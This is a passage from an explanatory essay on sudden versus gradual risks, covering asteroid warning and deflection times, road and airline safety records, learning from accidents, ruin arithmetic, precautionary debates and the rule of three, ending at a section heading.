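# Sudden and gradual risks, and why learning from accidents fails when the first failure is catastrophic

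## What separates a sudden risk from a gradual one?

Governments, insurers and safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. People pay less careful attention to timing, though some dangers arrive all at once and others build up over years. This matters because societies have learned to control most dangers by suffering the harm, finding out what caused it and changing something, which requires both time and survivors. Road crashes, climate change and a failure that destroys everything it affects differ widely in how much time and how many survivors they leave.

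A car crash lasts a second or two, but the risk of crashes is spread over millions of separate events every year, which makes it one of the better-measured dangers. The World Health Organization, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), put road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million, or more than 3,000 a day. Health Policy Watch, in *World commits to cut traffic deaths but US records lone vote*, reported an estimate from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation of 1.34 million deaths and almost 51 million injuries in 2023. The two death counts, which cover different years and are imperfect, differ by about 15%. There are still enough crashes for the institute to compare countries, and it found that road injury mortality rose 48.5% in Ghana and 13.2% in the United States between 2010 and 2023.

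Climate change is gradual, with no single moment of impact. Temperatures and sea levels rise over decades, instruments record the changes as they happen, and the damage, some of it permanent, accumulates.

The remaining case is hard to illustrate from human experience because we probably wouldn't have survived it. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), an asteroid about 10 kilometres across is still the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. They could not have used any lesson from that impact because they did not survive it.

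### Four properties behind one word

In everyday speech the crash and the asteroid are sudden and climate change is gradual. That usage runs at least four properties together:

1. Speed of onset: how long the harm takes to unfold once it starts.
2. Warning: how long beforehand people can recognise that it is coming.
3. Division: whether the harm comes in many small losses or in one large one.
4. Reversibility: whether those affected can repair the damage and carry on.

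These features often occur together, which is presumably why one word is used for all of them, but they can also occur separately. The Great Kantō earthquake of 1923 struck without usable warning. Minutes of shaking and the fires that followed killed more than 100,000 people and wrecked much of Tokyo and Yokohama. Japan rebuilt both cities, so the harm was fast but recoverable for the country, though not for the people who died.

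Asbestos disease develops slowly, yet it gives the patient no useful warning. A worker who breathes in the fibres feels nothing at the time. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, typically appears decades later, when the exposure is long past and doctors can rarely cure the disease. A country, however, can act on early cases, because people fall ill one at a time. Doctors can count them, and the government can ban asbestos while most citizens are still healthy.

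Whether a failure is recoverable depends on whom we are considering. A failure is unrecoverable if those affected cannot repair the damage and try again. This can be true for a patient, a company or a town even if the country around them can recover.

Irreversibility does not depend on speed either. The US National Research Council's report *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) illustrates this with a ball resting in one of two cups on a tilting track. If someone presses the far arm down a little and lets go, the ball settles back where it was. If they press far enough, whether slowly or quickly, the ball rolls over the middle into the other cup and stays there after they let go. Hysteresis is the name for this kind of permanent effect from a temporary influence.

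### Warning time and response time

Of the four properties, warning decides whether anyone can act before the harm is done. A warning's usefulness depends on how much time it gives compared with how long the response takes. Ten minutes is enough to clear a building but not a city.

Warning time runs from the first recognisable sign of a danger to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Response time is what people need in order to notice the danger, agree on what it is and act on it. A risk is *sudden* for a given society when

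warning time < response time.

A risk is *gradual* when its harm grows or repeats slowly enough that a response is possible before the harm becomes irreversible.

By this definition, a crash is sudden for the driver, who may have half a second to brake but needs about one second, while the risk of crashes is gradual for the driver's country, where officials can look at last year's deaths and lower a speed limit. A slow process also counts as sudden if the institutions that have to deal with it are slower still. This is reasonable because a society that needs forty years to respond has no practical chance of stopping a danger that becomes unstoppable in thirty. That is one reason climate tipping points (thresholds past which part of the climate system shifts into a new state) are hard to classify as gradual.

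### The same asteroid, ten years or ten days away

Asteroids are a useful example because the hazard is simple and both times can be quantified. Suppose an asteroid 140 metres across is going to hit the Earth. The impact will take seconds whatever anyone does, but the time available to act depends on when astronomers find the asteroid.

The usual plan is to ram the asteroid with a spacecraft, changing its speed slightly so that over time it reaches the Earth's orbit too early or too late to hit the Earth. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) treats a shift of 15,000 kilometres as a safe miss. Changing the asteroid's speed by roughly 1 centimetre per second ten years ahead is enough to produce that shift. NASA has tried the technique once, on an asteroid's moon about 150 metres across. Its DART spacecraft changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

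In *Options and uncertainties in planetary defense* (2018), Barbee, Bruck Syal and colleagues worked through a mission to deflect the asteroid Bennu. They allowed 64 months to build and prepare the spacecraft and 25 months to fly it there, so the response time would be at least 7.4 years between the decision and the deflection attempt.

If astronomers find the asteroid ten years out and governments decide at once, the spacecraft hits it with about 2.6 years left. The deflection has less time to build up, so the change in speed must be nearly four times as large, about 4 centimetres per second, or fifteen times what DART achieved. Scaling from the National Research Council's figures, a single five-ton spacecraft arriving at 10 kilometres per second could change a 140-metre asteroid's speed by roughly that much. An impact that strong might also break the asteroid apart, so planners would probably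 want to divide the push among several spacecraft. On this timetable, ten years is about enough, with very little time left for debate, so the risk is only just gradual.

With ten days' notice, moving the asteroid 15,000 kilometres would mean changing its velocity by about 17 metres per second, more than 6,000 times the change DART produced, and the spacecraft to do it would not exist. The risk is sudden with respect to prevention, because preventing the impact would take several hundred times longer than the warning allows.

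Evacuation has a shorter response time, however. *Defending Planet Earth* treats a small asteroid (10 to 25 metres) with days to weeks of warning much like a flooding river or a volcano about to erupt, where people leave the area. A 140-metre object would threaten a far larger region. A well-organised country might still evacuate many of its people in ten days, but it could not move their houses. The same asteroid with the same notice can therefore be a sudden risk to a town's buildings and a gradual one to its people, so classifying a risk as sudden or gradual requires specifying both the harm and the response.

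At the 2021 Planetary Defense Conference, specialists rehearsed a case between sudden and gradual: a fictional asteroid, somewhere between 35 and 700 metres across, six months before impact. In *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021) calculated that the change in velocity needed to deflect it would grow from 25.5 centimetres per second at six months before impact to 65.9 at three months, about the earliest a spacecraft could arrive. Deflecting a 130-metre asteroid would have required about 294,000 kilograms of impactors, launched on about 37 of NASA's largest planned rockets two weeks after discovery. They concluded that in reality nobody could have launched anything in time.

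The European Space Agency's *Lessons learnt from simulated strike* (2021) concludes that a more sensitive telescope survey running in 2014 would almost certainly have detected the asteroid on an earlier pass, and that seven years' warning would have made deflection feasible. This is optimistic given the 7.4-year timetable, because engineers would have to build faster than the Bennu study assumed. That may be possible, since *Defending Planet Earth* describes a hypothetical crash programme that launches ten spacecraft in four or five years. The asteroid is the same in both scenarios, which differ only in what people had built beforehand.

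To estimate how much warning real telescopes would give, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) simulated 17,424 asteroids on collision courses with Earth and checked which ones the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile would find during its ten-year survey (*Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*).

| Diameter | Found before impact | Median warning, if found | Found more than a year ahead |
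|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
| 20–50 m | 26.8% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| over 140 m | 79.7% | 1,218 days | 39.0% |

The bottom row is based on only 59 simulated objects, and the simulation leaves out everything other telescopes have found or will find. But even the median for the largest class, a little over three years, is well short of 7.4 years. Warnings for very small objects are currently much shorter. Astronomers have detected eleven asteroids just before they hit, with at most 21 hours' notice and about nine on average, according to *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026). An asteroid coming from the direction of the Sun can stay hidden until impact, according to *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper IV. Key Scientific Mission* (2026).

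The time it takes to agree on a response is harder to quantify than the time it takes to notice a threat or act on it. According to the Bennu study, without radar, several years of telescope observations may leave the odds of impact at 60 to 80%, and certainty may come less than a year before the collision. A government that waits for certainty can therefore have less than a year left to act, even if it had ten years of warning. In a simulation of 10,000 impacting asteroids, described in the Asteroid Institute's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (2019), some asteroids needed as little as a twentieth of the push that most did, because they passed close to a planet first and its gravity magnified any small change. The same sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether such asteroids will hit.

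Preparation can shorten the time needed to respond. For a nuclear mission, *Defending Planet Earth* estimates that designing and testing the critical parts in advance could cut the delay between decision and launch perhaps a hundredfold. Chabot (2025), in *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*, argues on similar grounds for practising a quick scouting flight to an asteroid of about 50 metres, a size that astronomers may well find late. In 1900, nobody could have deflected an asteroid however much warning they had, so the risk of impact was sudden for everyone on Earth.

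### Official definitions

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017, classifies disasters by onset. A slow-onset disaster, such as drought, desertification, sea-level rise or epidemic disease, "emerges gradually over time". A sudden-onset disaster follows an event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a volcanic eruption, a chemical explosion or a transport accident.

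Under that second definition, a disaster is sudden if it comes quickly or without warning, and the examples don't always do both. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines began to steam in April 1991, and the authorities moved tens of thousands of people away before it erupted in full that June. For those people the eruption was a gradual risk in the sense used above, though UNDRR's list has eruptions as sudden. Epidemics are on the list as gradual, but they can spread quickly. An infection that doubles every three days turns 100 cases into about 100,000 in a month, which is faster than most governments can agree on a response.

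The UN's categories still suit relief planning, where onset is a reasonable guide. Slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan an evacuation, as the Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions* observes, and sudden ones often call for urgent help. UNDRR also treats frequency separately and notes that the effects of frequent disasters can accumulate or become chronic, so it distinguishes how harm is spread across events from how fast it arrives.

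Climate scientists use "abrupt" for changes that can take decades. The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), a glossary from the UN's climate science panel, defines abrupt climate change as a large-scale change that takes place over a few decades or less, persists for at least a few decades and has substantial impacts on people or nature. Such a change can be slow compared with an earthquake, but it counts as abrupt because it is much faster than the changes typical of the system's history.

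*Abrupt Climate Change* gives two definitions. In the physical definition, a change is abrupt when the climate system crosses a threshold and moves to a new state at a rate the system itself sets, faster than whatever caused the change. In the definition meant for public discussion, a change is abrupt if it comes "so rapidly and unexpectedly that human or natural systems have difficulty adapting to it". Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What defines "abrupt" climate change?* calls the two complementary, though a change can meet the second without meeting the first. Steady warming might cross no threshold in the climate and still be too fast for people or animals to adapt to. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) gives the example of the mountain pika, a small mammal that gradual warming could drive out of its habitat and perhaps to extinction.

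Of the official definitions, the public one is closest to the one used above, because it also measures the hazard against someone's ability to keep up. It leaves out cases where people could have adapted well if they had started sooner.

### Catastrophic and existential risks

How suddenly a harm arrives doesn't determine how large it is. There is no agreed threshold for calling a risk catastrophic, but roughly, a catastrophic risk threatens harm so great that a whole country, or the world, could not cope with it using its own resources. An existential risk, in the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

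The difference is whether recovery is possible. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of its people, but an existential failure is by definition unrecoverable. *Defending Planet Earth* names the Black Death and the world wars as the nearest comparisons for an asteroid or comet impact that threatens civilisation, and concedes that its committee could not tell whether civilisation would prove fragile or robust. It considers the traditional ways of preparing for disaster irrelevant when an object able to destroy the species is a few years away.

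A flash flood can be sudden without being existential, and an existential risk could build up slowly enough for people to stop it. A risk that is both sudden and existential is especially hard to manage because people have too little time to respond before the failure and no chance to correct anything after it. The impact of a very large asteroid is one example, though a very rare one, and researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is another.

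## Why does learning from accidents work for cars and fail when the first accident is final?

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made about fifty changes to cover every cause they could think of, and the aircraft returned to service in March. About two weeks later, another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

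This time researchers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down to simulate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore open at the corner of a window. Wreckage from the seabed off Elba showed the same kind of damage. Each flight had stretched the cabin's skin a little, and the repeated stretching had caused cracks that grew until the cabin burst. None of the fifty changes had addressed this problem. De Havilland redesigned the cabin, and other manufacturers used the findings in their own jets.

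In the learning loop, people operate a system, it fails, and they investigate, fix the cause and operate it again. Aviation engineers have called this "fly-fix-fly". Its success with ordinary dangers makes it easy to overlook how much has to go right for it to work.

### What the loop needs

People can learn from an accident only if someone who can use the lesson survives. The two Comet crashes killed all 56 people on board, but the manufacturer, the investigators and the passengers of later jets were unharmed, so aviation could recover.

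Failures also have to be frequent enough to learn from, and one may not be enough. After the crash near Elba, engineers had a list of possible causes and no good way to choose between them. They learned that they had chosen badly only after a second crash.

To learn from failures, people have to be able to see that something has gone wrong. The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, observes that drivers survive rush hour in Paris because their slips have immediate, visible effects that they can correct. Operators of large chemical and nuclear plants lose much of that feedback because the plants are designed with defence in depth, which means several independent protections, any one of which can stop an accident. If one protection is broken and the others hold, nothing happens, and the fault can go unnoticed until the others fail too. Rasmussen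 expected finding such faults sooner to improve safety more than trying to reduce their number.

Slow harm is hard to see for a different reason: the evidence can take decades to accumulate. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report that it took about twenty-five years to gather persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful, and longer for lead and asbestos. People kept using all three in the meantime, so the error grew before anyone recognized it.

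Then investigators have to trace the failure to a cause that someone can fix, which is harder than finding someone to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces the capsizing to decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable, made by different people at different times. None of them could easily see how all the decisions fit together. He points out that people at work almost never follow the rules exactly, so investigators can always find somebody who broke one. If they stop there, another cause will probably set off much the same accident later.

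Learning from an accident requires enough time to make the fix and a next system similar enough to benefit from it. Rasmussen cites an estimate that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. In an industry that changes its technology every five years, those rules would be outdated by the time they were finished. He reports a similar problem in shipping, where designers and captains relied on established practice while ships were changing quickly.

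Learning from accidents also requires the lessons to reach people elsewhere who could use them. An American Academy of Arts and Sciences survey of nuclear accidents found that learning from them had been spotty, especially across national borders. A country can have the information it needs in another country's accident report and not use it.

### Roads and airlines

Road traffic meets these conditions about as well as any dangerous activity does. In 1966, when Congress set up the federal road safety programme, about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), a bulletin from the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 figure at 1.10, which is 80% lower. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died over the miles Americans drove in 2025, instead of about 36,640.

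Better emergency medicine and changes in who drives and where must account for some of this, but investigating crashes clearly led to many of the improvements, including fixes to earlier ones. The front air bags that became standard in American cars in the 1990s saved thousands of lives, but they inflated hard enough to kill a few hundred children and small adults in low-speed crashes. After each death, investigators could examine the car and the record of who had been sitting where. Within a few years regulators had allowed less forceful air bags and told parents to put children in the back seat.

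The fatality rate can also rise. By NHTSA's figures, it went from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, before falling again. Learning from accidents doesn't guarantee progress, but when about a hundred people die every day, officials soon know whether deaths are rising or falling. Deaths fell by an estimated 350 between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 8,120 to 7,770. If each death were an independent event, chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than about 130 between two such quarters, so three months are enough to detect a change of about 4%. The most recent figures, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), are 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year and a rate of 1.02.

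Airlines have improved even more, with far fewer accidents to learn from. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in *Airline safety* (2024) that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a fortyfold drop. In February 2009, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. No crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person after that until January 2025, when a jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67.

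Counting deaths is not much use for managing a risk this rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded one fatal accident worldwide in 2023 and seven in 2024, in roughly 40 million flights a year. Chance alone could explain the increase. If eight accidents fell at random across two equally busy years, they would split at least this unevenly about one time in fourteen. An airline regulator therefore can't learn much from annual totals about whether last year's rule worked. But it has a great deal of information about each accident, including flight recorders, wreckage, maintenance logs and often survivors. Airlines learn by studying each crash in depth, whereas road safety officials can also learn a lot by counting crashes.

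### Three ways to control a hazard

Rasmussen classified hazards by how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does, and argued that each class had led to its own way of managing risk.

One class consists of frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work. There are enough of them to measure safety directly by counting injuries and working days lost, and managers control the average level with statistical studies of past accidents. His earlier paper groups traffic safety with work safety, as something people can design from experience.

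Aircraft crashes, train collisions, ferry accidents and hotel fires belong to a middle class of hazards, where safety evolves in response to accidents. After each major accident, investigators work out what happened and designers change the system to keep it from happening again. Over decades, these changes build up several lines of defence against particular, well-understood accidents.

For nuclear meltdowns and runaway reactions in chemical plants, the acceptable time between accidents is so long, and the damage so large, that past accidents can't guide the design. Engineers have to analyse the accident before it happens. They give the plant several independent protections, so that a full accident requires all of them to fail at once. Operators can still learn from experience to a lesser extent, because each protection fails often enough on its own for them to measure its reliability. But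 engineers have to calculate how often all the protections would fail together, and the result is accurate only if the protections really are independent.

Rasmussen drew the three classes along a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees on a chart with logarithmic scales, which means that society accepts an accident ten times as large if it is ten times as rare. That may be a fair description of how countries have treated fires and factories, but it gives a strange result for the largest accidents. The world puts up with about 1.16 million road deaths a year. By the same rule, people would accept an accident that killed all eight billion of them about once every 7,000 years, or a chance of about 1.4% per century. Few people would agree to that, partly because the line equates eight billion deaths in one event with eight billion separate deaths, which leave other people alive to learn something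 and carry on.

The classes describe strategies that people developed under particular conditions, and Rasmussen himself thought that fast technological change made it necessary to reconsider them. They also leave out accidents that nobody survives. However bad a nuclear meltdown is, other countries survive it and can change their reactors. If an accident left no survivors, the analysis done beforehand would have to be right, because nobody could use the accident to correct it.

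### The argument in steps

The argument that learning from accidents can't protect people from a final failure has three premises:

1. To learn from a failure, someone has to survive it and be able to act on the lesson.
2. Some failures would leave no one able to do that.
3. Smaller failures and tests do not reveal enough about the full failure to prevent it.

It follows that learning from incidents cannot make people safe from failures of this kind.

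The premise that someone must survive a failure to learn from it is nearly true by definition, though the learner doesn't have to be the victim. Competitors can learn from a company's bankruptcy. People have even learned from the extinction of the dinosaurs, which is a large part of why astronomers take asteroids seriously. But if a failure destroyed humanity, we know of no one else who could learn from it.

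It is also fairly uncontroversial that some failures would be final, at least the impact of a large enough asteroid. Bostrom drew the conclusion in *Existential Risks* (2002): "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." He argued that people's habits for dealing with danger come from long experience with things like car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, all of which humanity as a whole could survive. Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work if nobody is left to learn. He concluded that people need foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before a disaster happens.

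Learning from accidents also fails when an irreversible disaster happens slowly. Bostrom's existential risks include what he calls "whimpers", in which a civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until nearly everything of value is gone.

The dispute over advanced AI is largely about the premise that smaller failures and tests reveal too little. If that premise is false, people can learn from small, survivable versions of the failure and never need to suffer the full one. The other two premises would still be true, but nothing alarming would follow from them.

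The Comet gives evidence both for and against relying on tests instead of accidents. The water tank test reproduced on the ground the failure that had killed 56 people. If researchers had run that test in 1951, probably none of those people would have died. But de Havilland had run a fatigue test in 1953, the year before the two crashes, and the test section had lasted about 18,000 cycles, which looked like an ample margin. Engineers had earlier loaded the same section well above normal pressure, which happened to toughen the metal around the windows. This made the result misleading even though the test was done in good faith, and engineers learned why only because of the crashes.

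Morone and Woodhouse looked more broadly at how the United States had handled environmental dangers up to the late 1980s, and they didn't find the series of disasters one would expect from trial and error. They had several reasons to expect it to do badly. A trial may cover the whole planet, and some errors, such as poisoned groundwater or a lost species, are partly or wholly irreversible. Evidence of harm comes late, and with more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States, nobody can watch them all. Yet although the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant exposed bad management, maintenance and design, the average radiation dose within fifty miles was less than 1% of what residents receive each year from natural sources. Thousands of recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another, had caused no known health problems.

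Morone and Woodhouse credit much of this good record to a set of strategies that regulators had worked out piecemeal. Regulators assumed the worst where they were unsure and added protections to limit the damage from mistakes. They also tested actively instead of waiting to learn from experience. If that explanation is right, people can learn a good deal about catastrophes without going through one. Morone and Woodhouse also list other explanations, including luck and harm that had not yet shown up. Some of these technologies may also never have been capable of the catastrophes people feared, in which case the good record is little evidence of how well the strategies would work against one that was.

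Whether people can learn about a large failure from a small one seems to depend mostly on whether both have the same mechanism. An aircraft cabin tested in a tank cracks for the same reason as one at 35,000 feet. NASA's test on a harmless asteroid's moon is useful for deflecting a dangerous asteroid because both obey the same mechanics, though the effect of an impact varies with what the asteroid is made of. But engineers who test each of a power plant's protections separately may learn nothing about a flood that disables all of them together. Sometimes the full failure involves a mechanism that is absent, or too weak to notice, at any smaller scale. People may not be able to tell beforehand whether a small failure has the same mechanism as the large one.

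### A system that halves its risk

A simple model shows how much it matters whether people survive the first failure. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing each time people use it, and they learn enough from each failure to halve that chance.

If failures are survivable, the first comes after 10 trials on average. The rate is then 5%, so the second takes another 20 trials, and the third another 40. The third failure is therefore expected around trial 70, and the rate after it is 1.25%. In general, the expected trial of the *n*th failure is

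10 × (2ⁿ − 1),

and the rate afterwards is 10% ÷ 2ⁿ. Each further halving takes about as long as everything before it, but the improvement adds up. The tenth failure is expected around trial 10,230, and by then the risk per trial is just under 0.01%. Without any learning, the same number of trials would have produced about 1,023 failures.

Now suppose the first failure is final. Nobody can learn from it and make the system safer, so the failure rate stays at 10% per trial, and the chance of getting through 70 trials is 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.06%. Even after 70 successful trials, the next would still carry a 10% risk. A system that starts with a constant failure rate of 1% per trial, lower than the survivable system's rate after three failures, still has only about a 49% chance of getting through 70 trials.

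To have a 99% chance of getting through those 70 trials, a system that cannot survive a failure would need a failure rate of about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000, from the start. Its builders would have to reach that rate by analysis alone, before the first trial. The system with survivable failures gets below it only after ten failures and about ten thousand trials.

The model so far assumes that people learn only from full failures, which is the most extreme form of the contested premise. Suppose instead that lessons from tests and minor faults halve the failure rate every ten trials, even without a full failure. That speed is arbitrary, but it shows roughly how much the premise matters.

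| Starting risk per trial | Learning without a full failure | Chance of getting through 70 trials | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.06% | 0% |
| 1% | None | 49% | 0% |
| 10% | Rate halves every 10 trials | 13% | 13% |
| 1% | Rate halves every 10 trials | 82% | 82% |

Learning from tests improves the 10% system's odds about two hundredfold, but the system is still more likely than not to fail, because most of the danger comes in the first few trials, before much has been learned. The best result requires both a low starting risk and fast learning. Both sides of the dispute therefore have reason to care about the first trials, even if they disagree about how much can be learned from tests.

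The last column follows from a general result about ruin, the mathematicians' term for a loss that allows no further trials. The chance of surviving every trial is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If the risk per trial stays constant, however small, that product shrinks towards zero and ruin is eventually certain. The product stays above zero only if the risks fall fast enough that their sum is finite, and no single trial is certain to fail. The risks in the last two rows of the table do fall fast enough, adding up to 2 and 0.2.

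Real systems may not improve that steadily. Duffey (2011) proposes a different learning curve, in which the accident rate falls exponentially with experience towards a minimum above zero. That minimum is tolerable for road crashes, where it means that some accidents continue, but when a failure is unrecoverable, the risks from repeated trials add up without limit. With a minimum of 0.1% per trial, the chance of getting through a thousand trials is at best 37%. Duffey also describes the underlying problem as a paradox, because people cannot learn without the events they want to avoid.

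### Does ruin justify a ban?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues based a rule for public policy on this arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They separate harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a connected system until nothing is left. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, but think it fails for ruin, because no finite benefit can make up for losing everything and because repeating a small risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain eventually. Under their rule, anyone proposing something that might cause global ruin must show that it is almost certainly safe, and scientific uncertainty is a reason not to proceed. They applied the rule to genetically modified crops, which reproduce and spread, but not to ordinary nuclear power stations, because they considered a meltdown terrible but local.

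Critics have objected more to applying the argument to genetically modified crops than to its arithmetic. Many biologists see no plausible way for such a crop to cause global ruin. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found none that food from these crops was less safe than other food. This finding doesn't directly answer Taleb and his colleagues, who worry about a rare event that would not appear in an ordinary record, but it does give them some reason to say what that event would be.

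The total risk from repeating an action depends on the chance of ruin each time, which has to be estimated separately. If that chance is 1%, a few hundred repetitions make ruin very likely. If it is one in a quadrillion, a million repetitions raise the total risk to only one in a billion, and almost any other worry deserves more attention. A rule against every action that could conceivably cause ruin would forbid nearly everything, because people can usually imagine some chain of events that ends the world.

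Refusing to act can also carry a risk of ruin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong precautionary principles on the grounds that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids risk also forbids the precaution. A society that banned rockets because of their dangers would have no way to deflect an asteroid. Taleb and his colleagues limit their rule to risks of ruin partly to avoid this kind of objection, and this limit helps with everyday hazards. It doesn't help much when either choice could lead to catastrophe, because people then have to compare probabilities.

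### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that demanding safety in advance was itself dangerous. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing errors by regulating what people may attempt, with resilience, which means letting people try things, notice what goes wrong and recover. He called the extreme form of anticipation "trial without error". He objected that people who must prove something safe before doing it will do very little, and will miss out on things that would have made them safer.

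Anticipation has victims too, though they are harder to identify. If a regulator delays a good vaccine by a year to rule out a remote danger, the people who die of the disease that year are casualties of the delay, but no investigator examines their deaths as a regulatory failure. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, the sociologist Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky wanted policy to aim at net benefit instead of no harm, and thought that expensive precautions could reduce safety overall by making people poorer.

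Safety measures can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argued that regulators had made nuclear plants more complicated by adding one protective system after another without recognising that they may interfere with each other. An engineer who adds a safeguard against an imagined failure gets no feedback about whether it was needed, but the operators have to work with it either way.

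This is a good argument about most things governments regulate, and the road figures support it. Nobody in 1966 could have written the rules that would cut the death rate by 80%. People found them by driving, crashing and adjusting. If regulators had demanded proof that cars were safe before allowing anyone to drive one, we would have no cars and would still face the dangers of horses.

Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky takes it too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that deliberate public health monitoring, a form of anticipation, deserves some of the credit for the improvement. He also objects that adding up total benefits and harms ignores who gets which,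 and people who suffer from somebody else's errors may not be consoled that society learned from those errors.

The political philosopher Goodin had already devoted a chapter of *Political Theory and Public Policy* to the flaws of incrementalism, the practice of making policy in small steps and correcting it along the way. He held that trial and error suits only errors that are small and reversible. A large error may do more harm than its lesson is worth, and an irreversible one may leave nothing to apply the lesson to. On this view, Wildavsky's examples are persuasive because they mostly involve small, reversible errors.

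Wildavsky did allow exceptions. By Short's account, he preferred anticipation when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. When either is lacking, he recommended relying more on resilience, since precautions taken in ignorance may do more harm than good. That is sensible advice for a new chemical that might make some workers ill, but not for a poorly understood danger whose first full failure would be final, because resilience requires being able to recover. Anticipation may well be clumsy and wasteful when people know so little, as Wildavsky said, but they can't use full-scale trial and error instead.

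Wildavsky's own account of why trial and error works has the same limit. Under his "rule of sacrifice", the stability of a system depends on its parts taking risks and sometimes failing. A market stays healthy because firms go bankrupt, and aviation became safe although two Comet airliners crashed into the sea. The rule applies only if the system survives the failure of its parts. Wildavsky also wrote that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" to stay able to cope with surprises. That advice can apply even to dangers that might be final, if small doses exist and their effects resemble those of the full dose.

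## What can a record without accidents prove?

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976 and flew for 24 years without a fatal crash. In July 2000, one caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The fleet had made roughly 90,000 flights by then, so its fatal crash rate was now far higher than that of ordinary jets, which had flown many millions of times. The 24 years without a fatal crash showed little about this risk, because 90,000 flights are too few to measure the rate of an event that should happen less than once in a million flights.

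### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time people use it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

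(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* uses without a failure. A system with that failure rate would fail three times on average in *n* uses, and would have about a 5% chance of not failing at all. For Concorde, the bound was about 1 in 30,000 flights. The true rate could have been much lower, but the record couldn't rule out one that high.

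When even one accident would be catastrophic, the rule of three requires an impractically long safe record. A 99% chance of getting through a century without an accident requires an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000, because (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.99. Showing that from experience alone would take about 30,000 accident-free years, around six times as long as people have kept written records. For nuclear war, the record is much shorter. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and no nuclear-armed countries have used them on each other in the 77 years since. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3.9% on the annual risk, and at that rate the chance of getting through a century would be only about 2%. The real risk may be far smaller, but 77 years without a nuclear war aren't enough to show it.

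Even these weak bounds depend on the risk staying the same. The Comet's cabin grew weaker with every flight, so its safe flights were no reason to trust the next one. The operating conditions have to stay the same too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another.

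### One failure in a billion hours

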